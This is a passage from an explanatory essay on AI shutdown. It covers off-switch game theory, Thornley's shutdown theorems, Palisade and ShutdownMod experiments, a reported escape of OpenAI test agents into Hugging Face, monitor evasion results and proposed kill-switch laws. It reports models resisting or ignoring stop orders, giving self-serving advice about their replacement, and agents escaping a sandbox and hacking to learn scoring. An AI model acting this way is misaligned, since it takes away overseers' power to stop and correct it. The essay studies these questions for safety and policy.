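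The result changes if the robot is certain of the action's value. If it knows that the action is worth +6 and that the human wrongly stops it 10% of the time, deferring is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, while acting is worth 6. The robot therefore bypasses the human in order to help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school, where the car should not give the child an off switch.

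A robot that doubts its own judgment will tolerate a lot of human error. Suppose the human in the 60% case sometimes allows a bad action or stops a good one. Deferring still beats switching off until the human is wrong about 47% of the time, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. But a robot that watches people will learn, and it will tolerate less error as its doubt shrinks. If the human is wrong 10% of the time, the robot stops deferring once it is more than about 94% sure that the action is good. So this robot would be safest when it is new and least likely to listen after years of experience, when people may have come to rely on it.

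Later papers have mostly confirmed that doubt is central. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the machine will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, and finds that its choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, let the human send messages about what they want and again find that the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

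*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. Without it, even a machine that is helping a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown. Suppose an alarm goes off in a power station and the operator reaches for the switch, but the machine can see that the alarm is faulty and that, by the operator's own standards, it would be better to keep running. More communication between the two never makes the expected outcome worse, but a limited channel can make the machine defer less.

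The game also assumes a machine whose final goal is to do what people want, which is the hardest thing to build. Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty alone. They imagine a machine that has to maximise the "internal satisfaction" of all humans but is unsure what satisfies them. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it is unsure only about which drugs to use. A machine that calculates pi for its own sake would have even less reason to consider human opinions.

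### The shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley defines the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Each requirement is easy to meet without the others. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, for example, shuts down reliably because it has no information that it can be shut down and no way to prevent it.

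Thornley proved three theorems about agents that know about a shutdown button and could interfere with it. Roughly, the first shows that an agent that cares whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press, according to its preference. The second suggests that a useful agent will often have such a preference. To do good work, it has to care about fairly small differences between outcomes, so it would be a strange coincidence if it cared about none of the differences the button makes.

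The third theorem shows that a more patient agent will give up more to prevent a shutdown. Suppose the agent would lose 10 points if it were shut down next year. If it values a point next year at half a point now, it will give up as many as 5 points today to be sure of preventing the shutdown. If it values that point at 0.9, it will give up as many as 9. This is a problem because people want patient agents for long projects. The imaginary pi calculator likewise had little reason to care about its switch once it heavily discounted later digits.

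Thornley's own solution is to train agents that have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent would work hard in the time it had but wouldn't care how much time that was. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others have trained agents in small grid games to behave almost exactly like this.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the solution has too great a drawback and the problem may be smaller than it looks. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he points out that an agent with no preference about how long a game lasts picks at random between a short game and a long one, even if the long one offers vastly more coins. Cullen and colleagues are aware of this. Such indifference would be bad in a system that keeps a hospital running but good in one that nobody fully trusts.

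Thorstad's main complaint is that Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. An urgent request from a human is evidence that something may be badly wrong, and an agent that cares even moderately about people would take it into account. Thorstad compares this to his dog, who would like to eat something unpleasant on a walk but drops it when told to. The dog doesn't always obey, he writes, "but he will not eat me". He argues that agents that don't always do what people want are likewise very different from agents so unconcerned that they would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

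Thorstad is right that the theorems alone don't show that a dangerous machine would ignore an order. That conclusion also needs a premise about how little the machine cares. But people have bred dogs for thousands of years to live with them, and everyone has met many dogs. Nobody has that kind of evidence about a superintelligence, so it seems fairer to call the premise unproven than unlikely.

### A proof that nobody could contain it

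In January 2021, news outlets reported a proof about computer programs as showing that nobody could control a superintelligence. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues, proves that no checker can take any program and its input and always decide correctly whether running it would harm people. Such a checker, if it existed, could keep a superintelligence from ever running anything harmful.

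The argument uses Turing's proof about the halting problem, which showed that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will end. Someone could take any harmless program and write a new one that runs it first and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if the harmless one ends. A perfect harm checker could therefore tell whether any harmless program ends, which is impossible.

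Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's six authors, ran a research centre at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. The institute announced that people would not be able to control superintelligent machines, and some headlines then reported that calculations showed control to be impossible. The proof is sound, but it establishes a much weaker claim.

The argument that no checker can correctly sort all possible programs into harmful and harmless doesn't depend on the programs being intelligent. It also applies to all possible spreadsheets or card games, which people use without much fear. As with the halting problem, the lack of one procedure that works for every program doesn't determine whether a particular program can be checked.

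A checker could also return "don't know" and block anything it can't prove safe. This avoids the contradiction, but the checker might block every machine capable enough to be useful. Another option is a time limit. If a program may run for only an hour, it is certain to end, and a procedure could in principle determine whether it does harm in that hour. In practice, the procedure would also have to predict how people and power grids react, which is a separate difficulty from the one Turing identified.

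Most importantly for a stop order, the proof is about predicting harm. An operator can cut the power after something goes wrong without having predicted it. The proof does rule out a method that could certify whether any given machine is safe, so anyone who wants a guarantee would have to build a machine simple enough to check. Today's language models are far too complex for that, and researchers have had to find out by experiment whether they obey.

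### Palisade's tests

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published the best-known experiments. In May 2025 it gave several models maths problems and told them that a shutdown would come after the third. The technology news site DIGIT reported that OpenAI's o3 avoided the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, even though the instructions included the words "allow yourself to be shut down".

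Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade then ran a much larger version, with thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. They published it in 2026 as *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. Partway through the maths problems, the model received a message that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. If the model still managed to answer later problems, the researchers counted that as shutdown resistance.

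With no order to allow the shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials, according to Thorstad's summary. The researchers then added an order to comply to the user's message. Resistance fell to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the order told it to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task. That fell to 2% when the order said that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

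One plain sentence accounted for nearly all the improvement in obedience in two of the three models, while Grok 4 required a sentence that few people would think of in an emergency. Models were less likely to obey the order when it came in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the user. This is surprising because developers generally train models to give the system prompt priority. In the worst case, a model resisted in 97% of trials despite an explicit order.

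Palisade Research has since moved the test from a simulated computer to a robot. In a report dated February 12, 2026, it found that a robot run by a language model could resist shutdown too. Explicitly telling the robot to allow shutdown made resistance rarer but didn't eliminate it in simulated trials.

### Were the instructions clear?

The models may have misunderstood what the researchers wanted. Their instructions were to solve the problems, and they then received notice of an interruption. A student who sees a notice during an exam that the computer is about to restart might well find a way to keep working, and most teachers wouldn't call that rebellion.

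Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, made this objection in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* after examining Palisade's set-up. The team read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out during the test and found that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main job. When the team stated clearly in the prompt that complying with shutdown came first, the model stopped resisting.

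Thorstad describes two more variations from the same team. Telling three leading models how to comply eliminated the resistance. So did telling them that they were being shut down because the operators were going to wipe them and install a more capable system. If the models had been trying to survive, this second message should have increased their resistance.

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never blamed the behaviour on a wish to survive. They also think that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of it, and that more work is needed to understand it. The two sides agree that the models resisted, that clearer orders greatly reduce the resistance, and that fear of death probably isn't the cause.

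They still disagree about how worrying this is, and the remedy depends on the cause. Better wording should solve the problem if the model misunderstood the order. If the model understood but put its task first, better wording helps only while the model gives it more weight than the task. Most of Palisade's results fit misunderstanding fairly well. Grok 4's 67% is harder to explain that way, because the order specifically addressed the conflict between obeying it and finishing the task.

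Even a misunderstanding would be a problem, because stop orders are short and hurried. Palisade's maths tasks seem to have produced a mild version of Russell's coffee problem, in which a robot resists being switched off because it has a job to finish.

Thorstad adds three reasons for caution: nothing harmful would have happened if the models had kept going, the study used one kind of task, and most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models. He reads the results for the other twelve as evidence against widespread resistance. That is reasonable for the runs with a clear order, but without one, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

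### Sixty-three thousand stop requests

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), a study by six researchers including Thornley, answers several of these complaints. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents at work and recorded what a model did next. They tested seven models on 150 tasks or sessions, using six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The recordings came from two standard sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with AI.

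Each model could also use a digital signature to check whether a stop request came from its trusted operator. This matters because a model may ignore a stop request that it classifies as a trick.

With the signature check available, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed at most 0.3% of the time on each benchmark. The worst result was 11.7%, for the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. Grok 4.6, a successor to the model that did poorly in Palisade's tests, stayed at or below 0.4%. These tests are too different from Palisade's for a direct comparison, but a poor record in one generation of models evidently doesn't have to continue in the next.

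The wording of the message affected how often the models stopped. In all three sets, they were most likely to stop when it said that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the work, which removes the reason to continue. The direct order "Stop now, please. Do not continue with the task" had the highest failure rate of the six messages on SWE-chat, at 2.7%. Qwen ignored it 18.2% of the time.

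Another message said that the agent had used 95% of its token budget and must stop immediately. Some models treated this as a reason to hurry rather than stop. Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

Doubt about who sent the request explains only part of the failures. On Terminal-Bench, the model called the request suspicious in 39% of failures, and it had used the check in few of these. On SWE-chat, 61% of failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In nearly a fifth of the SWE-chat failures, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, which looks like a clerical error. In about a quarter, however, the model said that the task came first.

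Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. They then ran tests in which they hid stop requests in files and search results that the models read while working, where the right response was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Ignored a real request, with signature check | Ignored a real request, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
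|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check who sent a stop request, the models tended either to obey false requests or to ignore real ones. Gemini nearly always stopped for its operator, but it usually stopped for a stranger's note in a file as well. Fable 5 almost never obeyed the note, but it ignored almost a quarter of the real requests. Spock never has this problem because the ship's computer seems to accept a compulsory directive from whoever is speaking, which would make a real system easy to sabotage.

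A signature check solves much of this problem, but it can delay the stop. Emergency stops on factory floors are designed so that anyone there can press them. If a machine obeys only the holder of a particular key, someone has to find that person before the machine can be stopped.

Low failure rates also add up when there are many copies. If each of 1,000 agents had a 0.3% chance of ignoring an order, independently of the others, about three would carry on, and the chance of all of them stopping would be only about 5%. A second order would probably stop the rest, unless they had ignored the first one for a reason that still applied.

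### What a superintelligence might do differently

The models in these tests had a task somebody had just given them, and they mostly dropped it when someone they could identify gave a clear order. That is good evidence that an order can work on current systems. A superintelligence that had picked up a different goal in training and valued it for its own sake would be a different case, and Biyani and colleagues say their tests don't cover such goals.

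Training might produce such resistance without anyone intending it. Models usually extend what they have learned sensibly, as Thorstad expects, so one that wouldn't steal a garden snake wouldn't steal an albino snake either. But *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for small sets of ordinary-looking training examples that cause unexpected behaviour. The search found 6,575 such sets, covering eight behaviours, including resistance to shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who looked at a sample of the data predicted the effect correctly 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Because the search was designed to find these effects, the study doesn't show how often they arise by accident, but it does suggest that a developer could miss them.

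A clever machine might also prevent the order from being given. *ShutdownMod* measures only the response to a request, so an agent that talked its operator out of sending one would get a perfect score. There are hints that models give slanted advice about their own replacement. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a better system should replace an existing one. Each model judged the same case twice, once as the existing system and once as the proposed successor. In most of the models, the assigned role overrode the merits of the case more than 40% of the time. When cast as the existing system, they raised drawbacks to switching that they dismissed when cast as the successor. Nobody had ordered the models to stop, so this wasn't disobedience, but an operator who relied on such advice might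 never give the order.

A model might also recognise that it is being tested. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. With the stop request included, the estimates averaged about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. For the developers' conversations in SWE-chat, the average was 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to genuine conversations. The models' obedience on SWE-chat is therefore more convincing, though some of them may still have noticed the test.

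The hardest limitation to overcome is that none of these models could have gained much by resisting. As the pi calculator example showed, a system that expects resistance to fail does better by complying, whatever its goal. A superintelligence might obey a thousand test orders for that reason, then disobey once it expected to succeed. To test for this, researchers would have to give it a real chance of resisting successfully, which they couldn't safely do with a machine they didn't already trust.

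## From "unplug it" to the AI kill switch

Cutting the power stops a computer whether or not it would obey an order, so unplugging it is the obvious fallback if a superintelligence might pass every shutdown test and then disobey when it mattered. People were suggesting this long before anyone could run such a test.

### The power cord

Alan Turing raised the idea in a BBC radio talk in 1951, fifteen years after his work on the halting problem. He thought that machines might come to think better than people, and that even if people could keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", humanity should still feel greatly humbled. Russell, who quotes the passage, comments that Turing didn't put much faith in the switch, but Turing's wording leaves that open. His point was that even a working switch would be humiliating to depend on. He also seems to have pictured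 people using it now and then to keep control, rather than saving it for one emergency.

By the 2010s, unplugging the machine had become a standard reassurance about AI. President Barack Obama told Wired in 2016 that somebody just had to stay close to the power cord. He was joking, but his suggestion depends on that person seeing the trouble coming. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson also used to recommend unplugging but later changed his mind.

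In 2019 Russell called "we can always just switch it off" perhaps the most common response to the risk among AI researchers. He replied, much as in his chess comparison, that people can't beat the champion Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares".

This is a good answer to people who think unplugging a machine must be easy because pulling a plug is easy. But the owner of a data centre can cut the power if they suspect something in time to do so before the machine prevents it.

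### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems when agents built on those models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI controlled the machines involved but still acted too late. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) lists the breach among the incidents that made people fear AI companies were losing control of their systems.

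According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI didn't find out that its own agents had probably carried it out until July 20, a week after the attack ended. It then moved to contain them.

OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agents at any point from July 11 onwards, because they ran on computers it controlled, but it didn't know there was anything to stop. Even after the victim announced the attack, OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own test. The first of the five conditions failed, so even a working switch was useless.

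There were also more agents than OpenAI had intended, and they were better connected. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, which makes the break-in a real example of an instrumental goal. Somebody who noticed one misbehaving agent and stopped it would have left hundreds of others running.

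OpenAI has since changed its emergency procedure, which Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) outlines. An AI monitor reads the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff then have 30 minutes to determine whether it is a false alarm. If they can't rule out the danger by then, they must pause the activity, even without proof that the danger is real.

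OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would have been plenty of time. But OpenAI is judging a new system by an incident it had already studied, and the next one may look different. The monitoring also depends on agents writing down what they are doing.

Half an hour is also a long time for a large group of agents, since 700 agents can do 350 hours of work in 30 minutes. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would save the half hour, but nobody would then catch a false alarm before it shut down something important.

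In a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described testing its sabotage monitoring against 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time, caught 8 every time, and caught the other 12 only sometimes. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which no longer exist. Real misbehaviour might be easier to spot than an attack designed to avoid detection. Still, if monitoring misses half the attacks, even a perfect kill switch that depends on it can stop at most the other half.

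### What the laws would require

Politicians have proposed several legal versions of the kill switch. None was in force in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Whom it would cover | What they would have to do | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Developers of certain powerful models | Keep the ability to shut a model down fully and promptly | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US Congress (2026) | Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose development took over $100 million of computing | Keep the ability to restrict or stop the model, and obey federal orders after an incident | In a House committee |
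| California's recommendations (November 2026) | Developers of large AI systems | Show that they can shut a model down, and obey state orders in an emergency | Governor's draft bill awaits the legislature |
| Calls for a British kill switch (2026) | – | – | Government rejected them in September |

Silicon Valley mostly opposed SB 1047. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) names OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face among the critics, who complained of "technically infeasible requirements". Elon Musk supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of their use. Two years later, he returned to the bill's shutdown idea, as CBS News notes in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

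Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) calls it "the breach behind the bill". The breach certainly helped the bill get attention, but the sponsors must already have had other reasons for writing it, because the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13, eight days before the disclosure.

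The Act proposes a range of controls rather than a single switch. It would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules. A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider gentler steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving the people who rely on it to an older version.

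Once the department decided that a "covered incident" had occurred, it could order a company to act. Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, interference with a shutdown, and hiding from a monitor. Also included is any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, this definition could cover a programming agent that deletes a failed test to make its work look finished. Because the definition is so broad, the Act's requirement that orders be proportionate would matter a great deal.

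A company that received an order would have to carry it out, warn its users as far as practicable, and preserve the model's records and weights (the numbers that make up the model). The Act's kill switch would therefore leave the model intact, so investigators could study it afterwards and somebody could switch it on again.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could still go to a federal appeals court. Ordinary violations would carry fines of up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. At that maximum, a company with the minimum $500 million of revenue would owe a year's revenue after 25 days.

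It is unclear whether the Act would have applied to the Hugging Face breach. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. The department could answer that the Act defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. A court might accept either argument. If new models first do unexpected things during testing, as happened here, the sponsors would do well to specify in the text whether the Act covers such breaches.

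Timing is a more basic problem. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI identified its agents on July 20, so its report would have been due on August 4, more than three weeks after the attack began. The federal power to order a shutdown would do little about an attack that was over in three days, though it might help with a crisis that lasted for weeks or a company that refused to act.

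On September 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that asked officials and outside experts to report by November 16 on whether a mandatory kill switch was feasible, but the order didn't impose one. The experts' recommendations would cut the reporting time to 48 hours and have the state license independent auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also let the state cap AI's role in designing its successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

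Under the recommendations, the state could order a shutdown before any harm occurred. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of humans losing control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The order would take effect at once, though a developer could ask a court to suspend it.

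Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, describes the shutdown power as a last resort for cases where the developer can't or won't contain its own system. A legal order gives an unwilling developer a reason to act, but it is hard to see how it would help if the developer can't contain the system. The state would then need another way to reach the machines, such as through the company that owns the data centre or supplies its electricity.

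Newsom announced in late November that his administration had drafted the legislation, and he asked legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. They were due back in Sacramento on December 7. If they don't finish in time, the matter will be left to his successor, Xavier Becerra.

Lieu wants his Act to pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers and he will be in the House leadership. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in mandatory kill switches from both parties, but the law firm warns that divided government makes any outcome uncertain. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, has also proposed a kill-switch bill.

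Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The rest of the title places the superintelligences in the United States, which is a practical problem for any country that doesn't host them. A British minister could order a British data centre to close but would have no authority over one in Texas, and a system running there could still affect Britain through the internet. British law could block access for British users, which would protect them from a bad product but probably not from an attack.

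### Which machines have a plug

Donald Trump has expressed the old confidence that people can simply switch a dangerous machine off. Axios quotes him as saying that people will "always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom." He then imagined someone using it on a robot they didn't like. In April 2026 he had told Fox Business that there "should be" a kill switch, as reported in Financial Express' *Donald Trump proposes a 'kill switch' for AI* (2026). He did not explain how it would work or who would control it. By September he was calling the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax".

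His vice president, JD Vance, advised the companies, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. This command is addressed to the builders instead of the machine. It would work very well if all the companies obeyed it, but each would have to trust its competitors to do the same.

Trump's little gear suits a robot, which has one body in one place. Large models run across many computers, and Axios points out that no single plug would stop them. But a system spread over thousands of computers can still have one owner who can turn them all off, so who controls the computers matters more than how many there are.

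Specialists mostly distinguish between an AI that has stayed in its original environment and one that has acted outside it. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, Nicolas Papernot, a computer-security researcher at the University of Toronto, explains that whoever deploys an agent can stop it by denying it computing power, but that this becomes much harder if the agent has acted outside its original environment. His example is an AI that spreads a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. People would then have to stop every copy on every device at the same time.

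Cleaning the computers "at the same time" is important because any that stay infected keep spreading the worm. Suppose 1,000 infected computers each pass the worm to one new computer an hour, and a team cleans 900 of them. If nobody does anything else, the remaining 100 will grow back to 1,000 in a little over three hours and to 1,600 in four.

Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, sorts AI systems into three levels of complexity. For a centralised system that its operator fully controls, he considers an emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible". The other two levels are decentralised, with AI programs that have permission to act on other software, files, machines or whole systems. Stopping everything at those levels would be much more difficult. For example, an agent may have sent a payment before the shutdown, and another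 company's computer will still complete it.

Thierry Poibeau of the French research organisation CNRS objects to the idea of a button that turns off "AI" in general, because many companies run different programs and services and nobody controls them all. He accepts that people can shut down a particular system if they control the machines and services it depends on. Papernot, Abbass and Poibeau therefore agree that a company can switch off its own model in its own data centre. The doubts begin when the model's activity has spread to equipment the company doesn't own.

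Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is probably trivial because "you literally unplug a cable", but that doing it on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do". He thinks local measures could be enough for the incidents so far. That seems right for Hugging Face, where OpenAI needed an earlier warning much more than a better switch. Vermeer has also explored the speculative idea of "hunter/killer" agents that would track down a rogue AI, though anyone who used such an agent would have to control it as well as the rogue AI.

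Engineers have some ways to extend a company's reach over AI agents. MuleSoft, part of the software firm Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials an agent needs to get into other systems, so an agent that is still running can't use them. MuleSoft claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. This is plausible for agents that depend on those credentials, but an agent that had stolen somebody else's wouldn't need them.

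A more ambitious idea is to build the switch into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety at Berkeley, suggests that each data-centre chip should stop unless it receives a message every minute.

The earlier stop orders, whether from an apprentice, a captain or a president, all have to reach the machine to work. Under Nitzberg's design, the authorities only have to stop sending a message, so a system that blocked their messages would shut itself down. To copy itself somewhere safe, the system would also have to find chips without the mechanism, which is why the think tank wanted countries to coordinate on putting it in all cutting-edge chips. Chips without it would still be in use for years, and the designers would need to protect the mechanism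 from attempts to bypass it.

The same design would create a new danger, because anyone who could interrupt the message could turn off every data centre that relied on it. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that mandatory switches would themselves be a threat. The title is too strong, but a hostile government would surely like the ability to switch off another country's AI, and so might a criminal who wanted a ransom. Several independent senders would make accidental or hostile shutdowns less likely, but they would also slow a deliberate one, since all of them would have to agree to stop.

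### The people beside the switch

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, doubts that a kill switch will work in the long run. According to Business Today, he told CNN that a superintelligence would be so much more capable than people that it could talk them out of using the switch.

This objection is serious because it applies even to the easiest case, one machine in one room with a guard beside the plug. It also applies to Nitzberg's chips, since somebody has to decide to stop sending the message.

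A fixed rule would help a little. Under OpenAI's procedure, a machine could avoid shutdown only by convincing the staff within half an hour that the alarm was false, which is harder than persuading them to wait. The company could also have people make the decision without talking to the machine, but they would still need information about what it was doing, and much of that might come from logs it had written or from other AI systems. Nobody knows how well such rules would work against the kind of machine Hinton describes, one far better at persuasion than any person.

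A superintelligence might not need to persuade anyone, though, if people had come to depend on it. Papernot expects cutting off computing power to become harder to use as a kill switch as institutions automate more of their work, because many legitimate activities would stop too. Businesses, public administrations and hospitals already rely on some of these systems. He calls the costs and drawbacks of such a shutdown "enormous".

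As a rough calculation, suppose a rogue system would do $1 billion of damage and a shutdown would prevent all of it. If shutting down costs $10 million, it is worth doing whenever the chance that the alarm is real is above 1%. If hospitals, banks and tax offices have moved their work onto the same system, so that a shutdown costs $500 million, the chance has to be above 50%. The operators then need fifty times as much confidence to shut the system down, even though it is just as dangerous as before.

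Companies may wait even longer than that. If a company would pay only a tenth of the $1 billion but the whole $10 million cost of a shutdown, it has a financial reason to wait until the chance of a real emergency exceeds 10%. Vermeer, making a similar point to Hall, says that even where a switch is trivial to build, "the incentives are just not aligned" to use it, because a shutdown carries competitive and operational costs. This is probably the best argument for giving a government the power to order a shutdown. Officials wouldn't lose customers, although they may well lose votes if the shutdown closes hospitals.

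If a hospital uses AI to check prescriptions or decide which patients to see first, suddenly losing it may lead staff to make fatal mistakes, as well as costing money. A backup can reduce the harm, just as spare aircraft would for a geoengineering programme. The AI Kill Switch Act has the department consider both the risk to critical infrastructure and a move to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version should work with the existing software, but it might share the fault that caused the emergency.

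TechTarget reports that some companies are asking AI suppliers for powers like a kill switch in their contracts. A hospital with such a contract could turn off a misbehaving agent without waiting for the supplier or a government. These contracts would let more people stop a machine, including those who would notice first that something had gone wrong at their own site, although each customer could stop only its own part of the system.

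Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, thinks companies have to decide in advance how they will respond. Without the right policies, he told Hall, "they have no prayer in a kill switch system". ControlAI, a campaign group, goes further in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* and suggests rehearsing by shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't take part. It compares these drills to the hourly tests of the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

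Ten minutes a year is less downtime than many online services have by accident. A drill could show whether the order reaches every data centre on the list and how long that takes. It would also let a hospital find out which of its wards can't manage without the AI, while staff know it will be back in five minutes. It wouldn't prove that a superintelligence would stay off, since a system could comply with a five-minute shutdown and resist a longer one.

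## Why the story persists

Specialists agree that a company can switch off its own model in its own data centre, but most doubt that one action could stop a system that had spread further. The idea that one command would be enough persists anyway, for at least five plausible reasons, though the evidence for most of them is thin. None of these reasons can settle whether a stop order would work, because people can pick up a true belief from an unreliable source, such as a television plot.

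### What people believe

It isn't clear how many people believe the story. In an American poll of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch and 6% disagreed, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). But the question didn't specify a mechanism, and someone could agree that there should be a switch because they trust switches or because they fear that nobody has built one. Unlike most of the other policy questions, this one also didn't make voters choose between two options. The 86% figure may therefore be a little high, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them.

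Other polls suggest that many people doubt AI can be kept under control. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes a Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, in which 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become so advanced that "humans won't be able to control it anymore". If 86% of the same group wanted a guaranteed off switch, at least 49% (86 + 63 − 100) would both want the switch and expect people to lose control. Those views are compatible, since people might expect to lose control because nobody will install a switch that works.

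Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) comes closest to asking about shutdown. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and tested their knowledge of what AI could already do. Just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive people, and fewer correctly judged its ability to act to prevent its own shutdown.

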